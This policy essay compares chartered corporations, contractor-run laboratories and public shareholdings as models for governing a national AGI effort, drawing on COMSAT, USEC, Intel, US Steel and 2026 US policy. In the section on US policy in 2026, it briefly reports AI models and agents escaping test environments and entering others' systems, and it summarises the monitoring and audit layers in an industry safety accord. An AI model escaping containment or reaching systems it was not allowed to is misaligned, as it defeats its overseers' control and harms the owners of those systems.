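# Chartered Corporations and Contractor-Operated Laboratories: Governance Lessons for a National AGI Effort

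## What these hybrids are, and what a national AGI effort would be

Governments that want a strategic technology have often turned to organisations that are neither ordinary agencies nor ordinary companies. The University of California has run the nuclear weapons laboratory on a federally owned site at Los Alamos, New Mexico, since 1943, at first alone and now with partners. In 1962 Congress authorised COMSAT, a company with private shareholders, to set up a commercial satellite network. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and Urenco, the company that grew out of that work, still supplies power stations.

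In all of these arrangements, the state wants something that people outside it are better at making, and it also wants to control the result. If it hires the experts into an agency, civil service pay and procurement rules will deter some of the best people. If it buys from them instead, they keep the right to refuse. The hybrids are attempts to avoid both problems, and they differ mainly in which parts of the enterprise the state keeps.

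Artificial intelligence now poses the same difficulty. A handful of American companies build the strongest frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. A national AGI effort, or state-backed frontier AI project, is any frontier AI project that a government owns, directs, charters or largely underwrites. As of December 2026, the United States does not have one. It has a presidential task force, a voluntary agreement with the companies, and a pending lawsuit over who decides what a model may do for the military.

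### Four forms on one scale

A wholly owned government corporation is a company whose only owner is the state. The best-known example in the United States is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 and which now runs dams and power stations across the American South. A chartered company with private shareholders is also created by a specific statute, which sets its purpose and powers. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, while a company or university supplies the managers and staff under a long-term contract. In a treaty-based consortium, the governments of several countries, or firms from those countries, hold the shares, and a treaty limits what the consortium may do.

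Five questions separate these forms better than their legal names do.

| Form and example | Who owns the assets? | Who employs the staff? | Who appoints the leaders? | Who bears the losses? | Who inspects for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned government corporation (Tennessee Valley Authority) | The state | The corporation, as public employees | The president, with the Senate's consent | Customers first, then the state as owner | For its reactors, an outside regulator |
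| Contractor-operated laboratory (Los Alamos) | The state | The contractor | The contractor, with the agency's approval | The state, for nearly all costs | Mainly the agency that sets the work |
| Treaty-based consortium (Urenco) | The joint company | The joint company | The shareholders, some of them governments | The shareholders | National nuclear regulators |
| Chartered company with private shareholders (COMSAT) | The company | The company | Mostly the shareholders | The shareholders, unless the state rescues them | Whichever regulator covers the industry |

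The rows run from most state control to least, judged by how much one government can decide without persuading anyone else. The order of the top two is debatable. The Tennessee Valley Authority has its own board and funds itself by selling electricity, so the federal government may have less control over its day-to-day work than over that of Los Alamos, where the Energy Department sets the programme and pays for it. A government can therefore have less control over an organisation it owns outright than over one where it owns only the buildings.

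The last column does not follow the scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal safety body, inspects the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors much as it inspects a private utility's. At Los Alamos, the Energy Department oversees the safety of work it commissioned itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority and Los Alamos both sit at the state-controlled end, so public ownership evidently does not determine who oversees safety, and the designers of a new body have to decide that separately.

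Applying the table to AI takes some care because the main asset is unusual. Unlike a plutonium building, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) fit on a set of drives, and whoever copies them has the model. Weights also become outdated quickly. A government that took title to a company's weights but lost its researchers would have a very good model for perhaps a year, and no obvious way to make the next one. For AI, the table's second column may therefore matter as much as the first.

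The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 put the US government's corporations under regular budget review and audit, after agencies had spent years setting up dozens of them with little supervision from Congress. It also forbids an agency to create or acquire a corporation to act for it unless a law specifically authorises it to do so. A president who wanted a national AI corporation would therefore need Congress to pass a statute. A contractor-operated laboratory is easier to start because the Energy Department can set one up by contract under its existing powers, though Congress must still fund it.

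### What people have meant by a national AGI effort

The best-known official proposal dates from November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The specific measures were more modest than that name suggests. The commission wanted the executive branch to have authority and funding for multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Secretary to give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority the government can attach to an order. The recommendation included no new laboratory, charter or safety regulator. It would sit below the bottom row of the scale above, as a very large purchase from private firms.

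DX ratings rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that features in nearly every version of a national AGI effort. One part of the Act lets the president require companies to accept certain government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Another lets the government demand information about industrial capacity. President Biden used that second power in an October 2023 order that made companies report on the training of very large models. The order involved no change of ownership, and President Trump revoked it about fifteen months later, in January 2025.

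Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has taken the Manhattan Project comparison more literally. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the government would gather frontier research into a single national project. Proponents of a rival forecast from the same year, "soft nationalization", expect government control to grow gradually as security worries mount. The government might begin with reporting duties and cybersecurity standards, then vet staff and restrict who the companies can sell to, and later take board seats or shares. A full takeover would be the last resort. They argue that at some point in this process it becomes hard to distinguish regulating a company from nationalizing it.

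Their case against an outright takeover is partly ideological, because American policymakers have favoured private competition for decades. It is also practical, because the big technology groups have integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses, and shareholders would fight a seizure in court. Price is now a larger obstacle than it was in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, had laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

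Critics of the forecast think these obstacles would matter little in a real emergency. If the government came to believe that the country's survival could depend on the technology, they argue, it would find the money and a legal justification for measures that amount to a takeover. Proponents answer that control doesn't require ownership. They argue that a government concerned about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China can get what it wants in those areas without also taking responsibility for a consumer chatbot. The disagreement is mostly about how frightened officials would become, and neither side had much evidence about that in 2024.

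The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest existing thing to a federal AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, and to use it to train models and AI agents for research. Contractors run sixteen of the department's seventeen laboratories, so the mission already relies on one of the four hybrid forms. But its goal is faster science, which is much narrower than AGI, and the frontier companies take part as partners. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements with the department in December 2025. The order does not give the government ownership of those companies' models.

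### Where the United States stands in December 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or entered other people's systems. The federal response was lighter than any of the plans above. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose terms fill one page. Trump has ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

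Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control the signatories promised. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not break into systems. An internal team will check that those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the company's board will receive all the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The external evaluator is the closest the accord comes to an outside regulator, meaning a safety body that neither sets a project's goals nor answers to those who do. It falls short because its findings go to the board of the company it evaluates.

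The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text allows only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord carries no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Basu noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed and told reporters that it was only "a start".

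On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named that day were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, added Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to the list.

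These are senior people, but Stan described their body as having no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. Stan also pointed to an awkward overlap in Ferguson's roles. Ferguson's commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments, while the body Ferguson sat on was meant to coordinate with both companies.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. Unlike COMSAT's, this charter did not come from an act of Congress. Its adoption started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for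 companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Four days after the meeting, Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described the Force as focusing on existing law to get companies to behave responsibly.

None of this answers any of the table's five questions in the state's favour. The companies own the models, employ the researchers, choose their own leaders and bear their own losses, and the accord leaves the safety checks to them and to evaluators who report to their boards. This only partly matches the soft nationalization forecast. Its proponents were right that Washington would not seek ownership, but they expected alarm to bring tighter control, and the alarming summer of 2026 brought a voluntary pledge. The reporting system may become the first means of government control. It may also stay voluntary, in which case it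 will depend on the companies' willingness to report their own failures.

The Pentagon had already put much stronger pressure on a single supplier, Anthropic. The company had sold its Claude models for national security work under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27, and that Anthropic refused on February 26.

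In a public statement that day, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the change. That would have been a hard case, because a company may turn down a priority order for something it does not supply. The dispute would have been over whether Claude without its restrictions was the product Anthropic already sold or a new one. Instead, Trump and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" at the end of February, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Croxton (2026) observed in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

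Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling also remained in effect (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Amodei signed the accord at the White House four days after the appeal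 ruling.

The appeal judges split on whether a supplier that builds limits into its product and tells the customer about them can still be a security risk, a question any state-backed project would face. For the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, ABC News reported. The dispute would continue in a different form under government ownership. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government would hold the weights and could order the limits removed, but it would still need the contractor's staff to do the work, and they could resign.

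On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not acted on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20.

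## Control through charters, directors and shares

The Pentagon tried to control Anthropic from the outside, first by demanding new contract terms and then by barring its products. A government can also build its influence into a company by writing the charter, choosing some of the directors or owning some of the shares. The satellite company COMSAT is a good test of charters and government-appointed directors because the government owned none of its shares, so any influence officials had over it came from the law and the board.

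### Why Congress chose a private company

In 1961 AT&T looked like the natural owner of a satellite network. It ran most of the American telephone system and had the customers, the engineers and its own satellite design. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why Kennedy's officials disliked the idea. They expected AT&T to serve only developed countries, while Kennedy wanted satellites to help win poorer countries away from the Soviet Union. They also expected AT&T to use medium-altitude satellites. The military preferred satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above one spot on the Earth and therefore work with simple, portable ground stations.

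Officials agreed much less about the alternative. The Defense Department wanted private ownership, mainly because it thought a public system would need a new law, which would take too long to pass. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and it thought a public system would look better abroad. The Justice Department also leaned towards public ownership because it feared a private monopoly. The Defense Department got private ownership, but the administration still went to Congress for legislation.

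Lee Loevinger, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, sat on the committee that drafted the bill. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he recalled that the committee had seriously considered a corporation that the government would own and run, somewhat like the Postal Service. The Senate then argued over ownership too. Robert Kerr of Oklahoma essentially wanted to give satellites to AT&T, while Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted government ownership. Kefauver's side talked for so long that the Senate voted to cut off debate, which it had not done on any bill since 1927.

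Part of the dispute was over who had paid for the technology. Leonard Marks, one of the company's first directors, told the COMSAT History Project that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on satellite technology and turned it over to COMSAT for nothing, with a mandate to look after the public interest. A senator could fairly object to giving that technology to AT&T, and another could fairly doubt that a new agency could run a telephone business. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, called the outcome a compromise. Congress neither gave the system to the carriers (the telephone and telegraph companies) nor excluded them, and it rejected ownership by any single company or by the government in any form.

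Under the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, COMSAT reserved half of its shares for carriers that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved and offered the other half to the public. The first sale raised $200 million, and according to Forethought, investors wanted more shares than were available. After that sale, the carriers together could never own more than half of the voting shares. No other shareholder could own more than a tenth, and foreigners could own at most a fifth of the shares outside the carriers' half.

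Comsat's board had fifteen members, all American citizens. The communications carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No single carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which stopped AT&T from filling all six carrier seats.

### What officials could order and what they could only advise

The Act also spread a long list of powers across the government.

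| Who | Powers over COMSAT under the 1962 Act |
|---|---|
| President | Choose the founders and three directors, with the Senate's consent; approve the articles of incorporation; keep the company's work under continuous review; supervise its dealings with foreign governments "as may be appropriate"; secure government access to the satellites |
| State Department | Receive notice of every foreign negotiation and advise on foreign policy; start the process for compelling service to a particular foreign place |
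| NASA | Launch the satellites and charge for it; advise the FCC and the company on technical questions |
| FCC | Regulate prices and accounts; approve the technical design; license ground stations; approve borrowing and any shares after the first issue; block or order expansion; ensure competitive bidding for equipment and fair access for all carriers |
| Attorney General | Ask a federal court to stop conduct that broke the Act or went against its purposes |

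Several of these powers were weaker than they look. COMSAT had to notify the State Department of its foreign negotiations and keep it informed of their progress, but the Act did not oblige the company to follow the department's advice. NASA had little leverage over COMSAT's plans because it had to supply launches on request for the system that the FCC had approved. The Attorney General could sue over conduct inconsistent with the Act's purposes, but those included contributing to "world peace and understanding", which would probably have been hard to enforce against a communications company in court.

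The FCC had most of the powers that could bind COMSAT, and it used them to decide what business the company could be in. In the mid-1960s COMSAT wanted to lease thirty circuits directly to the federal government. The FCC decided that COMSAT was a "carrier's carrier", allowed to sell capacity to telephone companies but not to end users. Ted Westfall, an executive at one of the carriers, told the COMSAT History Project that his side had supported that limit in the original legislation to protect its customer base. The ruling kept the government from buying directly from the company it had created, and it helped carriers that already had six seats on COMSAT's board.

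The FCC was tougher on the carriers later. In the early 1970s COMSAT applied to build one domestic satellite system for AT&T and another for everyone else. Jerome Breslow, the company's corporate secretary, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984) that the FCC feared COMSAT would dominate the market and made it choose one. COMSAT kept the AT&T work and joined other companies as a minority partner in a separate domestic venture. The FCC also wanted COMSAT's international monopoly kept separate from its new businesses, so that the monopoly's customers would not subsidise them. It would not let anyone be an officer of both the parent and the new subsidiary, so Breslow, who had been doing paperwork for both, had to give up one of the jobs.

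Loevinger had expected little from the FCC. Like most antitrust lawyers of the time, he thought regulation of a monopoly was "something between ineffective and sham", and he distrusted the FCC especially after a run of scandals. The FCC's record is better than he feared, though uneven. It shaped the company more visibly than any other part of government did, but in the thirty-circuits case it did so in a way that suited the incumbents.

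### Three votes in fifteen

Loevinger believed the presidential directors were his idea. With the Senate close to deadlock, he suggested to Nicholas Katzenbach, the Justice Department official negotiating there, that the President appoint some but not all of the board. He thought this did as much as anything to get the bill through. When the interviewer asked what the three directors were supposed to do, he said they "represented the government's interest, if you like". He had no particular kind of person in mind.

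The Act was no more specific. It set their terms at three years but gave them no separate duties, staff, veto or obligation to report to the President. "It doesn't say anywhere what they're supposed to do," Breslow said in an interview. In his view, they had the same fiduciary obligations as everyone else on the board, meaning a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders.

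Herman Schwartz published "Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation" in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965, and the general rule on such directors has changed little since. After the rescues of General Motors and the insurer AIG in 2008 and 2009, the law professor Reinier Kraakman explained, in a column excerpted in Harvard Law School's *Kraakman in NYT*, that directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders even if the federal government appointed them. General Motors' directors were supposed to make sure that it built cars people wanted to buy, not cars that would please a congressman with a factory in his district. Kraakman added that government-appointed directors still face extra pressure to respond to public needs.

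Suppose a president had wanted COMSAT to open an unprofitable link to a poor country. A director appointed by the president could have argued that the link would help the company's reputation in Washington, but could not properly have voted for it just because the president wanted it. The government had a better route. If the Secretary of State advised that the link was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it.

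The three presidential directors could still decide a vote if the six carrier directors and the six public directors disagreed, since a majority of fifteen is eight. That may be the best argument for the design. But Breslow's account suggests that such votes almost never happened. The board worked by consensus, and if a director had doubts, the others usually postponed the matter and tried to satisfy him. Breslow could recall only two real splits, neither led by a presidential director. In one, a senior COMSAT executive on the board refused to support a joint venture with IBM. In the other, before the company had sold any shares, a Chicago banker insisted that his own bank should handle COMSAT's stock transfers.

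COMSAT's founders had run the company themselves before it had any managers, and the board stayed closely involved in its management. Until about 1979 the board had to approve any spending above $100,000, so managers needed its permission to buy a single piece of ground-station equipment. The three presidential directors could therefore learn a great deal about the company by reading their board papers, but the Act gave them no way to use that knowledge on the government's behalf.

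Successive presidents did not treat the seats as a means of control either. For the first appointments, Lyndon Johnson picked the country's most prominent businessman, union leader and educator: Frederic Donner of General Motors, George Meany of the AFL-CIO and Clark Kerr of the University of California. Kerr resigned after attending one meeting because his university's governing board met on the same Friday each month as COMSAT's, and neither board would change its date.

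Later presidents often left seats empty. One of the three seats became vacant in 1974. In April 1975 the White House announced that Gerald Ford would nominate Donner and Meany for new terms. It said Meany's previous service had run until 1972, but by Breslow's account he had never left, because the Act let directors stay until someone replaced them. A list in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library shows nominations pending for all three seats. The third nominee, Edward David, was still awaiting Senate confirmation when Ford left office. Donner retired in January 1977, and for the next two years Meany was the government's only appointee on the board.

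Jimmy Carter eventually filled two seats in 1979, with a campaign supporter and an old friend who ran an insurance company. Ronald Reagan's choices included a former White House aide and two people whom Breslow described as politically active. Reagan did not have a full set of his own appointees until 1984, more than three years into his presidency.

Breslow thought the presidential directors had been valuable. He was well placed to judge, though he still worked for COMSAT when he gave the interview. He praised Donner's business sense and said Meany was effective because COMSAT was "a highly political company" and Meany had political strengths. These are benefits to COMSAT, which suggests that a government that appoints a powerful figure to a company's board may end up giving the company a political ally.

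By 1985 Loevinger had become sceptical of the whole approach. He called it "an illusion" to think that an institutional arrangement will preserve a particular interest, because nobody can predict whom future presidents will choose or what those people will think. He also warned that few people, himself included, can accurately say what they believed more than twenty years earlier. His remarks are therefore better evidence of what he had learned than of what Congress intended. The empty seats are firmer evidence because they don't depend on anyone remembering a motive.

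### When the carriers left

The balance Congress wrote into COMSAT's board lasted about ten years. AT&T and the other carriers were COMSAT's main owners and customers, and they also competed with it through their undersea cables. This had some advantages. Foreign telephone authorities did not take COMSAT seriously at first, and Breslow had heard that AT&T's executives travelled to Europe to tell them they should. It was also an obvious conflict of interest, so the board set up a committee from the beginning to check that contracts with AT&T and other insiders were fair to COMSAT.

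The carriers then began to sell their shares. ITT, the second-largest of them, sold many of its shares in 1967, but the Act still entitled the carriers to six directors however few shares they held. COMSAT asked for a change, and in 1969 Congress amended the rules for electing the board. From then on, the number of carrier directors fell in steps as the carriers' holding shrank.

In early 1973, AT&T decided to sell its COMSAT shares, which the FCC had ruled it must do before it could have its own satellites for new domestic services. It would elect three COMSAT directors in May and sell in June, leaving the new shareholders with directors chosen by AT&T for a year. AT&T agreed to nominate people whom COMSAT's management had suggested.

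This also changed what the three presidential directors could do, although they kept the seats the 1962 bargain had given them. Ordinary shareholders now elected nearly all of the other twelve directors, so the three could no longer decide between two equal blocs. Something similar could easily happen in AI, where Microsoft, Amazon and Google own parts of companies that they also sell computing power to and compete with. A charter that balanced those interests today might need rewriting within a couple of years.

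### Shares without control, and control without shares

In 2025 the United States tried two other methods, which make a useful pair because each has roughly what the other lacks.

In August of that year the government agreed to buy just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paying with grants it had awarded the company but not yet handed over. The stake is passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and the government promised to vote with Intel's board on most questions. It also received a warrant, a right to buy another 5% at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The warrant discourages Intel from giving up that control but doesn't forbid it. Otherwise the shares strengthen Intel's management, which can normally count on the vote of a very large shareholder.

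The government's real influence over Intel came from political pressure rather than its shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Intel warned investors that having the government as a major shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, where it earns most of its revenue.

In June 2025, the US government received a golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto named decisions regardless of the size of its stake. Trump required this before he would let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Without the government's consent, US Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift jobs abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants early. The government can also appoint one independent director, but it receives no share of the profits. Trump holds the veto while he is president, and afterwards it passes to the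 Treasury and Commerce departments.

The veto first mattered about three months later, in September 2025, when US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Commerce Secretary reportedly told the company that Trump would use his powers to prevent it, and US Steel dropped the plan without the government having to cast a vote or go to court.

British experience is a reason not to read too much into one success. Margaret Thatcher's governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatised, partly to stop unwanted takeovers. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1988, the government could have resisted but let the purchase go ahead after BP gave assurances. The following year it gave up its golden share in Jaguar, and Ford bought the carmaker. A veto leaves the decision to whoever is in office, and they may have changed their mind about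 its purpose.

| Arrangement | Government's shares | Board seats | Veto | Does the government gain if the price rises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMSAT, 1962 | None | 3 of 15 | Through the FCC | No |
| Intel, 2025 | Just under 10% | None | None | Yes |
| US Steel, 2025 | One golden share | One | Over named decisions | No |
| Sanders bill, 2026 | 50% | As many as its votes can win | Over most shareholder decisions | Yes |

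### The 2026 proposals for AI companies

The smaller of the two main proposals is a reported 5% federal stake in OpenAI. At OpenAI's reported target valuation of $1.4 trillion, the stake would be worth $70 billion, almost eight times what the government put into Intel. The stake alone would give the government very little control, because a 5% shareholder normally cannot elect a director or block a merger if the other shareholders disagree. Any say over how OpenAI trains or releases its models would have to come from a separate agreement. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced any transfer of such shares.

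Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake ten times as large. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies would pay a one-off tax in newly issued stock, enough to give a public fund 50% of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund. Its existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the business. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to its staff, it would owe the fund a matching amount. A company that underpaid would face a penalty that took the public holding up to 60%.

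The tax would reach well beyond the famous laboratories. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. These businesses would have 90 days to separate from their owners' other operations. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI laboratory from its search engine, and the laboratory would lose the search revenue that helps to pay for it.

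A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the shares. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security, and others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing public funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court has narrowed this kind of protection in recent years.

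The commission would choose representatives to sit on company boards rather than sit on them itself. It would use its votes to elect as many of them as it could, which might be far more than half the board. In an ordinary corporate election, each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, and many private shareholders never vote, so a fund that always voted its 50% could fill every seat on some boards. The company would also have to hand over the same proportion of each class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding a special class with extra votes.

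Sanders's bill addresses the problem that COMSAT's presidential directors had. The fund's representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. A representative could vote to delay a profitable but dangerous model with legal protection that no presidential director of COMSAT could have counted on. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so someone who wanted to release the model quickly could cite fair competition or solvency.

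Two clauses might work badly. The first bars the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates "the competitive conduct" of rival AI companies. This is sensible protection against a government-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from getting all the leading laboratories to slow down together, which is one of the few things an owner of half of each could otherwise do. The second requires the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and to report yearly on boardroom decisions. The yearly report covers only commissioners who sit on company boards, however, and another part of the bill bars commissioners from doing that. As drafted, the public would learn little about what the fund's representatives do on those boards.

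Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends at the beginning of January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. The general idea has support even from AI companies. According to the bill's findings, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior". Neither proposal, as described there, includes a commitment by a company to give up half its shares.

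### Would an owner regulate less strictly?

The main objection to all such stakes is that a government which profits from a company will be reluctant to restrain it. If a safety rule delayed OpenAI's next model and took 10% off a $1.4 trillion valuation, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion on paper, and one with half the shares would lose $70 billion. Under Sanders's bill, voters would also see the loss, because Congress could spend 5% of the fund's market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments to the public and on services. For half of OpenAI, that comes to about $35 billion a year. The fund would not have to sell shares to raise the money, so the companies would also face pressure to pay large dividends.

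There is decent evidence that governments regulate what they own more leniently. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), compared public and private power plants and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. But governments owned these facilities outright, and most had no share price to protect, so the study supports the worry about lenient treatment but does not show that investment gains cause it.

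General Motors is closer to the AI proposals but harder to interpret. The Treasury took a majority of the company in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that was eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal road safety agency had looked at the problem in 2010, while the Treasury was the largest shareholder, and decided not to open an investigation. But it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so the 2010 decision does not by itself show that government ownership influenced the agency.

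People who favour public stakes reply that shares give the government information and a veto, which regulators often lack, but this depends on the terms. The Intel shares came with neither. The US Steel veto has worked at least once, but it came with a single share that pays nothing, so the government didn't need to invest to get it. The government owned none of COMSAT, yet the FCC could refuse the company's requests to borrow money, issue shares or expand, and the company had to report to the President and Congress every year.

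For AI, this suggests keeping the veto and leaving the profits to a different body, or to no public body. A golden share could require government consent before a company sold itself to foreigners, moved model weights abroad or released a model above some level of capability. This veto would be harder to use than the one over US Steel, where workers, and then the Commerce Secretary, would hear about a plant closure. An AI company can train a dangerous model, or use one internally for months, without anyone outside knowing that there was a decision to veto. The golden share would be of little use unless the government had its own people inside the company or a legal right to its test results.

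## Private owners with a public duty

A veto can stop a company from acting, but it is less useful when the government wants the company to continue work that costs its shareholders money. USEC, which enriched uranium for most American nuclear power stations, had a duty of this kind from 1998 to 2013, when it answered to private investors while acting as the US government's only agent for buying fuel made from Russian nuclear warheads.

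### How the government sold USEC

Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion, and the industry prices the work in separative work units (SWU). In the 1950s the government built two enrichment plants for its weapons programme, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio, and it later switched them to reactor fuel. The plants pumped uranium gas through filters, and electricity made up about half of their costs. European rivals such as Urenco used centrifuges, which needed far less power.

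In 1992 Congress moved the business from the Energy Department into a wholly owned government corporation, which was to run commercially and prepare for sale. A 1996 law set conditions for the sale. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the sale had to provide for the company's long-term survival, the continued operation of the plants and a reliable domestic uranium industry. The government was to seek the highest price only where that did not conflict with these aims.

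The July 1998 sale of USEC raised $1.9 billion. Investors paid about $1.4 billion for the shares, and USEC borrowed the other $500 million and gave it to the government. Thomas Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (2001) explains that a share sale alone could not match other companies' bids of more than $1.8 billion for the whole business. The loan left the newly private company with about $40 million a year in interest to pay.

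The board approved the sale by three votes to one, with one abstention. Less than two years after the sale, Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, described the meeting to Congress from transcripts the union had gone to court to obtain. One director, William Burton, had repeatedly asked for a briefing from national security officials and was told that it "might inflame the market". The board's financial advisers stood to earn $7.5 million in fees if the sale was approved. Miller's testimony is in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000).

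USEC took the Russian uranium purchase with it into private ownership. In February 1993 Russia had agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons over twenty years. Neff, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher who first proposed the idea, estimated that this was equivalent to about 25,000 warheads. Russia would dilute the uranium to reactor strength and expected to earn about $12 billion. USEC would pay for the enrichment, which was roughly two-thirds of the fuel's value, and sell the fuel to power companies. The remaining third was the value of the natural uranium, and from late 1996 USEC covered it by giving Russia an equal amount of natural uranium to sell.

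### Stiglitz's objection

The economist Joseph Stiglitz served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, and later chaired it, while officials were debating the sale. He told the hearing that the sale carried serious risks and almost no benefits. His main argument was that a private USEC would make more money by taking less Russian uranium, while the government wanted as much as possible out of Russia as fast as possible. Each unit of enrichment USEC bought from Russia replaced one it could have produced itself, and the council calculated that producing it would cost less than buying it.

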